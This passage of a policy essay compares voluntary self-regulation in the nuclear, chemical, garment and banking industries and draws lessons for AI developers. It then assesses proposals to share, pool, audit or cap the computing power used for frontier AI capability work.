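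The mutual would combine the work of INPO and NEIL. It could inspect developers, borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. It could also refuse to insure a developer until it adopted certain precautions. An uninsured developer could not lawfully operate, so this would be a much stronger threat than a bad rating. Trout contrasts this arrangement with a weaker law that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of general AI insurance. Under that law, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would mostly find out where the risks were by waiting for claims.

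Before the Three Mile Island accident, US reactor operators had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned pool. Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutual insurers do better, because their members have more reason to watch one another. But one accident is weak evidence for that, and the membership rules of NEIL, a mutual, did not prevent the trouble at Peach Bottom.

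The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Trout cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that insurers will struggle to tell how much riskier one AI company is than another. He replies that premiums could depend on a company's size and on where customers use its models, and that insurers could require particular precautions. Such premiums might discourage developers from deploying models too widely, but they would not reward care, because a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay about the same.

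The pool would also be very small. NEIL insures dozens of plants, mainly against damage to the members' own property. An AI mutual with five equal members would face claims from the public, and a single $2 billion claim could cost each member $400 million. The members would have a strong reason to inspect one another, but might also use inspections to burden a competitor. If they all used the same flawed training method, several might need to claim at once.

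A single insurer could even have a reason to keep standards low. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so research that improved normal practice could make the other members liable for more accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, but that would probably require another law.

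Others worry that private regulation would leave the government with too little expertise. Trout accepts the concern but points out that private and government regulation can support each other, as when insurers develop a safety standard and then lobby the government to require it. The Peach Bottom case partly supports the worry, since only the NRC could order the plant's reactors to stop.

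## Why did voluntary programmes in chemicals, clothing and banking turn out so differently?

INPO and FINRA each work alongside a government regulator that can close a business. Programmes in chemicals, clothing and banking have had less regulatory backing, and their results range from extensive factory repairs to the end of an entire programme. The main trade association of the American chemical industry made every member adopt a safety code, but didn't check whether they followed it. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh, two groups of clothing companies inspected factories there under different rules. A climate alliance for banks, which once had nearly 150 members, closed less than five years after it opened.

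### The chemical industry's safety code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of people in the United States with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

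The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members ratified it in October 1989, and from then on a company had to adopt it to belong to the association. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes set out what companies should do but not what they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender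 but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law requires most large plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not the owner belongs to the association. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Only 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

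The members were larger than other companies and better known, judging by how many business students recognised their names or brands. They had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other companies with similar plants.

After 1990 the industry cut its toxic emissions faster than before, but most of the improvement came from companies outside the programme. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. Measured plant by plant, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Members also fell behind similar companies on emissions by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had shown no benefit, but advised caution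 about saying it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reported a worse result. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

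Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relied partly on a company's other plants. For example, if Dow faces pressure from neighbours in New Jersey, it has more reason to belong to Responsible Care, and its Louisiana plant then belongs too, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. This works only if Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other, which they assumed and tested indirectly. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but they did not find in either version of the paper that members cleaned up faster.

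### Adverse selection or slackening?

The members may have done badly because of adverse selection, with dirty companies joining for the good name, or because companies slackened after joining, once the good name protected them from criticism. An AI body would need to know which, because it can deal with adverse selection by screening applicants, but to prevent slackening it has to keep checking its members.

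King and Lenox found some signs of adverse selection. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. But the companies that left did too, and the mix of members hardly changed. The members' poor record in 1990 is also weak evidence about their motives, because most of them presumably already belonged to the association when it adopted the Responsible Care code and would have had to resign to avoid it.

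The evidence that members slackened is somewhat better, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger still found higher pollution among members after trying to correct for who joined. King and Lenox suggest that members had less to fear from neglecting their plants, because after an accident they could point to their membership as proof that they followed accepted practice.

Another possibility is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme, which then improved faster than members did. In that case, Responsible Care could have helped clean up the industry while making its members look worse than outsiders. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the decade King and Lenox studied, but nobody knows how much of that fall Responsible Care caused.

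### Accidents and outside certification

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using one method, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%; using another, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66.

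A chemical company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which can kill its workers and destroy its plant, but less reason to cut steady emissions, which mostly harm other people. A code without penalties can therefore be useful where companies want to improve but don't know how, since members can learn from one another. If the same holds for AI, developers may need little enforcement to share fixes for flaws that would embarrass them, but much more to hold back a model that would make money.

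The chemical association tightened its checks slowly. In 1996 it had members review one another's management. In 1998 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, asked participating plants for information the programme required them to share, and only 25% were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to have a certificate, valid for three years, by the end of 2007.

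Certification made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found a similar result for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

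Outside audits may still help, since an effect can be real but too small or too uneven to detect. Certification also came late. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues found that after 1995 members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies, perhaps because the others had caught up. They add that by 2002 the association recognised that government rules had caught up with the programme's requirements.

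What auditors check probably matters too. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, they check whether a company has a system for planning, carrying out and reviewing its safety work, but a company with such a system could still choose modest targets. The White House Accord has a similar weakness because its auditors assess a developer's internal controls. A developer could have excellent procedures and still have a model that hacks into hospital computer systems. Auditors would be more likely to notice this danger if they also had to test the model.

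Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that the council's members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it gives no figure for companies outside the programme, so we can't tell how much of the reduction the programme caused.

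### Two responses to Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but managers sent several thousand garment workers back in. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Shortly before the collapse, auditors working to a voluntary industry standard had visited two of the factories.

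Foreign clothing brands responded with two safety programmes. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (unrelated to the White House Accord) was a contract between brands and trade unions. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, led by Gap and Walmart, was an association of brands only, some of which had refused to sign the Accord because it was legally binding. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) compared the two programmes in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, using 69 interviews, visits to four factories and published documents.

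| | Bangladesh Accord | Bangladesh Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands from Europe, North America and Asia; two global and eight local unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America |
| Who governed it | Brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Mostly business representatives and outside experts; unions only advised |
| Factories | More than 1,600 | Roughly 700 |
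| Binding duties on brands | Pay fees, keep buying from Bangladesh for two years, accept arbitration | Pay fees |
| Suppliers dropped by September 2016 | 41 | 97, with action under way against 138 more |
| Repairs in 2018 | About 85% of the hazards found in first inspections, by May | 93% of required repairs, by December |

Both programmes sent engineers to inspect factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and published the results. A factory that failed to make its repairs could lose the business of every brand in the programme, a severe penalty for a supplier that depended on a few foreign customers.

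The programmes differed more in how their rules could be enforced against a brand. Under the Accord, a union could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the ruling in the courts of the brand's home country, but nobody could bring such a case against an Alliance member. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously allowed two global unions to proceed with Accord cases against two fashion companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*. Both companies later settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

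Workers also had stronger protection under the Accord. It protected anyone who refused to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, whereas the Alliance protected refusal only when there was "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost all its Accord customers, while under the Alliance each brand decided whether to keep buying from it.

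### What the repair rates show

The Alliance's and the Accord's repair rates are hard to compare because the figures come from different months and the Alliance had less than half as many factories to deal with. The Alliance also dropped suppliers far more often. By September 2016 it had suspended more than a tenth of its factories, compared with less than 3% for the Accord. Its better repair rate therefore does not show that binding rules achieved nothing.

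A programme can raise its average repair completion rate by dropping the slowest factories, even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose 100 factories have completed 80% of their repairs on average, and the worst ten have completed only 30%. Dropping those ten raises the average to about 86%. Workers in the dropped factories may be in as much danger as before, making clothes for less careful customers.

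*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) describes dramatic gains in building safety under the Accord, but substantial delays in completing repairs. When the Accord's first five-year term ended, fewer than 200 of its factories had fixed every problem found in the first inspections. The Alliance reported more than 400 such factories at the end of 2018.

The two programmes also influenced each other, which makes it hard to compare their rules. They agreed on common inspection standards and accepted each other's inspections at factories they shared. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a "levelling up", in which critics compared the Alliance with the Accord and the Alliance's brands had to match some of the Accord's terms. For example, the Alliance created a labour committee and, at the committee's request, added a rule against punishing workers. The Alliance got good results without binding its brands to much,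 but it might have done worse without the Accord.

The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that specialist inspections, published results and a believable threat of lost orders got many repairs done under both programmes. The audits before Rana Plaza rarely had such consequences, though brands and factories also came under much more public pressure after the collapse. Factories that supplied neither group came under a government-run programme with much less money, and their repairs went more slowly. Those factories tended to be smaller and had no large foreign customer insisting on repairs, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either.

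Some brands, including Gap and Walmart, stayed out of the Accord because of its strict terms. But they joined another programme with the same building standards, so many of the factories they bought from were inspected anyway. A strict AI regime might similarly lead the developers that reject it to form a milder one. That could help if both used the same safety tests and outsiders could compare the results, but it could do harm if the milder group mainly gave its members a respectable answer to critics. The Bangladesh programmes avoided this partly because an engineer from either one could see whether a factory had fire doors.

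### The banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance opened in April 2021 with United Nations support. Its members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Each bank set its own targets under common guidelines and had to explain any departure from the process, according to the campaign group BankTrack. The guidelines originally required targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

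The member banks made the rules themselves. In 2024 they updated the guidelines in a vote that needed a turnout of more than half and approval from two-thirds of those voting (UNEP FI, *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines*, 2024). From November 2025, the new version extended targets to capital markets work, such as helping companies issue bonds. Without this change, a bank could have met its lending target by arranging bonds for an oil company instead of lending to it.

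The large American banks left before that requirement took effect. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, the six largest US banks withdrew between late December and early January, according to ESG Dive. Five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks, and then Japanese lenders. By April 2025 the alliance had 129 members with combined assets of US$47 trillion, according to Sustainable Investor's *NZBA Softens Mandate for Members* (2025). It had lost about a seventh of its members since its peak but over a third of its assets, which were roughly US$74 trillion at the peak.

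On 15 April 2025 the alliance loosened its rules. Members now had to aim for warming "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. BankTrack reported that setting targets was now recommended rather than required, and that banks no longer had to include capital markets work. According to Ethical Marketing News' *Net Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, the alliance said that conditions had changed and that many members now faced government reporting rules. ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions* links the softer target to banks in countries with high emissions, such as China and India.

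The alliance loosened its rules but still lost members and closed. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, announced its departure the day the rules changed, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In August the alliance paused its work and asked the remaining members to vote on replacing it with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

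### Political pressure or weak rules?

Political pressure is the best explanation for the first departures. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The allegations predated the election, but they became more threatening once a hostile administration was about to take office. The six banks left within a few weeks of one another, and the guidelines had not recently become stricter. The coming rule on capital markets may still have mattered to banks such as Goldman Sachs that do a lot of capital markets work, but it can't easily explain why banks kept leaving after the alliance had dropped the requirement.

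Weak rules help to explain why the departures spread so far. A bank lost very little by leaving. It could keep its climate targets and still use the alliance's guidance, which remains public, as Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports. The alliance offered no insurance, certificate or other members-only benefit valuable enough to outweigh even a modest legal risk. Each departure also made it less useful to the remaining banks. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. The information-sharing group described earlier loses members in the same way.

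Stricter rules might not have helped. Requiring a year's notice before leaving would have kept the American banks in through 2025, but also exposed to lawsuits and political attacks, and some might never have joined on those terms. Penalties for leaving could have made the antitrust accusation more plausible, because the alliance would have found it harder to describe its targets as commitments that each bank made individually. The way to protect members from this pressure is to settle the legal question before they join. A later section covers how antitrust law applies to AI developers.

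Six companies signed the White House Accord alongside a president who supported it, and they would lose little by leaving. A later administration that disliked the agreement could turn membership from a political advantage into a burden, as happened to the American banks. An election would be less likely to undermine an arrangement that also gave its members something they needed for their business.

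### What a small group of AI developers could copy

Members of the Bangladesh programmes mostly policed other companies, an advantage that an AI body would find hard to reproduce. Walmart could stop buying from a dangerous factory and order the same shirts elsewhere, so enforcing the rules cost it fairly little. Four AI developers would have to enforce rules against themselves and their direct competitors. The closest equivalent to a clothing brand is a large customer, such as a bank or a government department, that refuses to buy models from a developer without a satisfactory outside test.

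Expulsion also removes a larger share of the members in a small group. The Accord could drop 41 factories and still keep more than 97% of those it covered. If a body of four AI developers expelled one, it would lose a quarter of its members and perhaps the one that most needed supervision. A heavy fine or a delay to a single launch would penalise the developer while keeping it in the body.

Outsiders need information to tell whether a voluntary programme is working. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because every large plant had to report its emissions, including plants outside the programme. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. This is still nearly true of AI, because developers choose much of what they publish about their safety tests. A shared regime could require its members to report incidents and test results in a common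 format, but only a law could require non-members to do so. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes need both impartial checks on compliance and pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation. Chemical certification produced no measurable gains, which suggests that impartial checks alone may not be enough.

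| | Responsible Care | Bangladesh Accord and Alliance | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130–160 US chemical companies in the 1990s; compulsory for members of the trade association | More than 200 brands in the Accord, 29 in the Alliance | Nearly 150 banks at its peak |
| Checking | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Specialist engineers, with published reports | Banks set targets and explained any failure to follow the process |
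| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | Unsafe factories lost orders; Accord brands also faced arbitration | None that deterred banks from leaving |
| Result | No sign of faster pollution cuts; probably fewer accidents in the early years; no measurable gain from certification | Most required repairs completed by 2018 | Mass departures, looser rules, closure in 2025 |
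| Implication for a few AI developers | Test the models as well as the company's procedures, and keep checking after admission | Find someone outside the group, such as large customers, who can make a failed test costly | Settle the legal risks first, and offer a benefit that members would lose by leaving |

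## How would agreements to share or limit computing power work?

An agreement about computing power, or compute, could give members a much better reason to stay than the climate alliance gave banks, which lost very little by leaving. A developer that lost its compute could not train its next model. But most of these agreements are only proposals, and none of the arrangements compared earlier makes developers pool their chips or caps how many they may use. The US government gives researchers computing time under a pilot scheme, and it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. OpenAI has also made a promise that might one day lead it to lend chips to a rival.

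Compute appeals to people who design agreements because they can count it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips have measurable features, such as memory and operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that many of the steps in making the chips are each done by one to three companies. By comparison, each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

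A count of chips doesn't show how they are being used, and companies can dispute even the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes in rules based on it.

Four kinds of agreement are possible, and they need quite different participants and checks:

| Design | Status | Who must join | What someone must check |
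|---|---|---|---|
| Give compute to outside researchers and evaluators | A US pilot exists; larger schemes are proposals | One donor is enough | Whether the researchers get it, and what they do with it |
| Pool compute between rivals | OpenAI's promise exists; a broker is a proposal | Two developers | What the shared chips run |
| Limit the share used to advance capabilities | Proposal | Every developer near the frontier | All large workloads, and each company's total compute |
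| Sell chips or cloud services only to members | Export controls exist; a link to safety rules is a proposal | Chip makers, cloud companies and their governments | Where the chips are and who rents them |

### Compute for outside researchers

A developer can give away computing time without waiting for its rivals. If A donates 5% of its compute to a university group that studies deception by AI models, everyone can use the published findings, and the gift is just as useful if B and C give nothing. But this also leaves B and C with little reason to give anything.

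The US government's pilot, the National AI Research Resource, supports AI research in general. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* puts its initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a unit of compute. Most of the machines were not available all year, and many were already busy with other research. AI projects received a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations of computing time, roughly a third of the amount above which EU law presumes that a single model is among the most capable.

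The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require much larger contributions. Each frontier developer would use a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research that it publishes, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The requirement would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it to make their models more capable.

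If companies had to publish the work they did with compute set aside for safety research, auditors would mostly need to confirm publication, rather than make the difficult judgement of what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would gain little, because it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The drawback is that a company would keep its best code out of any experiment that exposed it, so researchers would be studying something less like its real models. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

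### Pooling between rivals

Suppose developer A wants to run a large safety test before a launch but can't spare enough chips, so developer B lends it some. Only the two of them need to agree. Felstead lists shared compute for safety work among the ways laboratories could collaborate, because it would allow faster testing, help smaller developers, and keep companies from neglecting safety for lack of resources. B would want to know that A was using the chips for the test and not to train its next product, and A would worry about putting an unreleased model on a competitor's machines.

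OpenAI's 2018 charter goes much further. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and will assist it instead. The rival doesn't have to sign anything or promise the same in return. The charter still contained this promise when Felstead quoted it in 2025.

The promise would reduce the number of teams racing. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues, five teams that didn't know their own or their rivals' capability had an 80% chance of disaster. If one withdrew, the other four would each choose a slightly higher safety level, and the risk would fall to 75%. The gain is small because four teams would still be racing. If all the followers kept the same promise, the leader would have no rivals left in the race.

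The charter's terms are vague, and OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor shared its values, was close enough to success and deserved its help, while its own staff and investors hoped to win. OpenAI might also give the competitor only safety advice, which would be less likely than extra chips to speed up its work.

### A broker that charges for the added risk

Kapelko's June 2026 proposal would have a broker arrange for laboratories to pool chips, data and research findings that might be worth more together. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are usually unprofitable because of the cost of negotiating and policing each one, including the cost of writing a contract without first revealing secrets. A specialised broker could find a suitable combination more cheaply.

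The broker would charge a Pigouvian tax, which is a fee equal to the expected harm the deal causes by speeding up the race. The money would pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and so make later systems safer. Taking part would be voluntary and the fees would cover the scheme's costs, so it would not need a world government to impose it.

In the earlier racing example, firms started racing once the prize was worth about 21, although being first was worthwhile on average only above about 328. Kapelko aims to close that gap. With the same figures, the chance that the system is safe would have to rise from 80% to about 99.7% to close it. Kapelko proves that the gap would eventually close if deals kept coming, each fee bought the same improvement in safety research, and not too much of that research made AI more capable.

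The most serious weakness is that pooling can speed up capabilities, as Kapelko acknowledges. Two laboratories that combine their chips may finish a dangerous system sooner, leaving less time for safety research. In the model, such deals are harmful on balance without a fee. A fee supports safety research, but it doesn't slow the laboratories back down, so the research has to succeed before they finish. Some of that research may also make models more capable, and Kapelko shows that if too much of it does, giving the broker more capacity won't fix the scheme.

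Setting the fee is also hard. Kapelko's formula is:

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is how quickly that research makes a system safe, D is the loss from a disaster, k is the factor by which pooling multiplies the laboratories' value, and μ is the yearly growth of that value without pooling. Nobody knows D or λ with any confidence.

Suppose two laboratories are each worth 300 and pooling makes them worth 1% more, for a joint gain of 6. Their value grows by 10% a year, and two years of research give an 80% chance of safety. If a disaster costs 1,000, the fee is about 32, so they refuse the deal. If it costs 100, the fee is about 3.2, and they accept. Kapelko expects the gains to far exceed any reasonable fee, but in this example they do so only if the possible disaster is fairly small.

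Refusing a dangerous deal is a good outcome, but it leaves the broker with no money for research. The laboratories might also deal with each other directly if that cost less than the fee. Kapelko answers that the broker could exclude them from future deals, and that in a small group everyone would notice. The threat of exclusion works only if the laboratories expect the broker's later deals to be worth more than the fee they avoid now. The model also splits every gain equally, which a laboratory that contributed most of the chips might not accept.

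### Dean and Larsen's plan to limit capability work

Instead of sharing compute, developers could agree to devote less of it to making models more capable. They could still use the chips for other work. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving customers and developing new applications. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

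Such a limit needs every developer near the frontier to take part, and it needs a way to see how each one uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, sets out a four-step procedure for doing this.

Each company logs all the chip-hours it uses in a database. For a research job, the entry includes the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links to any AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started. When a model serves a customer, the company records which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the results are used for training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storing it.

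The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines and new ones it hasn't started using.

The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip conversion rates, an estimate of the error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

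**Outside audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might report before any limit applied:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

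Elsewhere the paper puts capability work without pacing at 66%, presumably because that figure includes the 2% that feeds into training. With pacing, capability work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

### What counts as capability work?

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This includes compute used to train a more capable model, run experiments that improve algorithms or data, produce or filter training data, and run AI systems inside the company for any of these purposes. If a developer creates a method that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor but also makes the model better at programming, the whole project counts as capability work.

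A broad definition of capabilities work restricts some useful safety research, but a narrower one would encourage companies to rename their projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and under which a cut in capabilities work slows progress even if companies change or reframe their activities to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield exclude some work so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and the public can still use the models and learn what they can do.

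Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That keeps the rule simple, but one researcher with a good idea could make later training runs more efficient. A limit on compute would slow down tests of that idea but wouldn't slow researchers in coming up with it.

### Loopholes and the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen say their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around a limit. Of the seven kinds of attack they identify, those that worry them most include using compute outside the company and classifying capability work as something else. Both could happen without anyone lying outright. For example, a company might pay another firm to produce training data, or managers might gradually approve more generous labels for their own projects. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure state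 explicitly that the company isn't doing these things.

AI Futures Project sees the same danger in outside work. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers' use. It also warns that companies could generate training data before a complete pause and save it for when the pause ends.

The random sample would help detect false labels. If 10% of the compute that A calls non-capability work is really capability work, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include some. However, a project's description might not reveal its purpose.

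Executives might also lie, or employees might conspire without the leadership knowing. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry a penalty. Companies could first make the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under a regulation with real liability. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would probably check it more carefully.

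Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the limit, though the system is still a proposal. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it claimed. That would still be far below 64%, so the audit could confirm a large cut even if it could not settle a dispute over a few percentage points.

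The auditor would need access like that of an embedded evaluator. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic has promised such access and OpenAI has announced at least some form of it. Checking compute across borders would be harder. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. David disclaims expertise, so this is only weak evidence about how far the tools have come.

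### Why a limit on shares also needs a limit on totals

Suppose developer A has 100 units of compute and uses 64% of it for capability work. It joins an agreement and cuts that share to 20%, but also triples its total compute to 300 units. It now uses 60 units for capability work, only 6% less than before, even though the share fell by about two-thirds. Without the agreement, it would have used 192 units at the old share, so the rule still prevented a large increase.

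Capping each member's total compute would fix this but could help an outsider. Suppose A, B and C were each about to have 150 units and agree to stop at 100. Each cancels an order for 50 units, and D, an outsider with 100 units, buys all the cancelled capacity and now has 250. If D uses 64% of its compute for capabilities, that is 160 units, compared with 20 for each member.

| Capability compute | A, B and C, each | D | All four |
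|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 96 | 64 | 352 |
| Agreement without D | 20 | 160 | 220 |

Total capability work falls by more than a third, but the largest programme grows from 96 units to 160 and now belongs to D, the developer that refused the rules. If danger depends mainly on the most advanced model, the agreement may have increased it. D could expand this way only if chips were its main constraint and it could afford more of them, but leading developers meet both conditions often enough to make the risk realistic.

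A better rule would cap the number of units each member uses for capabilities and let it keep the rest of its chips for customers. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a similar hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research and development. A, B and C would then not have to cancel their orders. D could still buy the members' AI services and use the output to train its own models, so the members might have to refuse some of D's business. The next section covers whether competitors may lawfully agree to do that.

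Letting members keep buying chips also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If A had 300 units when the agreement collapsed, it could go back to using 64% for capabilities. That would immediately put 192 units into them, three times as much as before the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, under which both countries would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. The extra chips could help make AI safer, but they would also speed up an uncontrolled advance if the deal failed.

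Chinese developers are the outsiders most likely to benefit if American companies cut their capability work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expects that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. It puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models. China is also short of chips.

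ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up much of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. For example, if each step takes ten times as much, a developer that cuts its compute from 64 units to 20 falls back only about half a step. This is reassuring for members that fear being overtaken, but it also means that the cut adds less time for safety work than its size suggests.

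### Chips and cloud services for members only

D could not have bought the cancelled capacity if the sellers had been barred from supplying developers that didn't follow the rules. Belfield proposes that governments make access to the newest AI chips conditional on following such rules. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run. Access would be an unusually valuable benefit of membership, because no developer can compete at the frontier without chips.

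A reluctant developer's consent matters less here than in the other designs, but the chip makers, the large cloud companies and the governments that can regulate them have to take part. There are few chip makers, and Nvidia has already signed the White House Accord, although the Accord's terms don't include turning customers away. Some developers would be harder to pressure because they design their own chips or already own enough chips. Cutting off new supplies would hurt such a developer only when it needed to expand.

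Belfield would extend the condition to countries through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Every chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly check where chips had gone. Later, chips might have built-in features that report their location.

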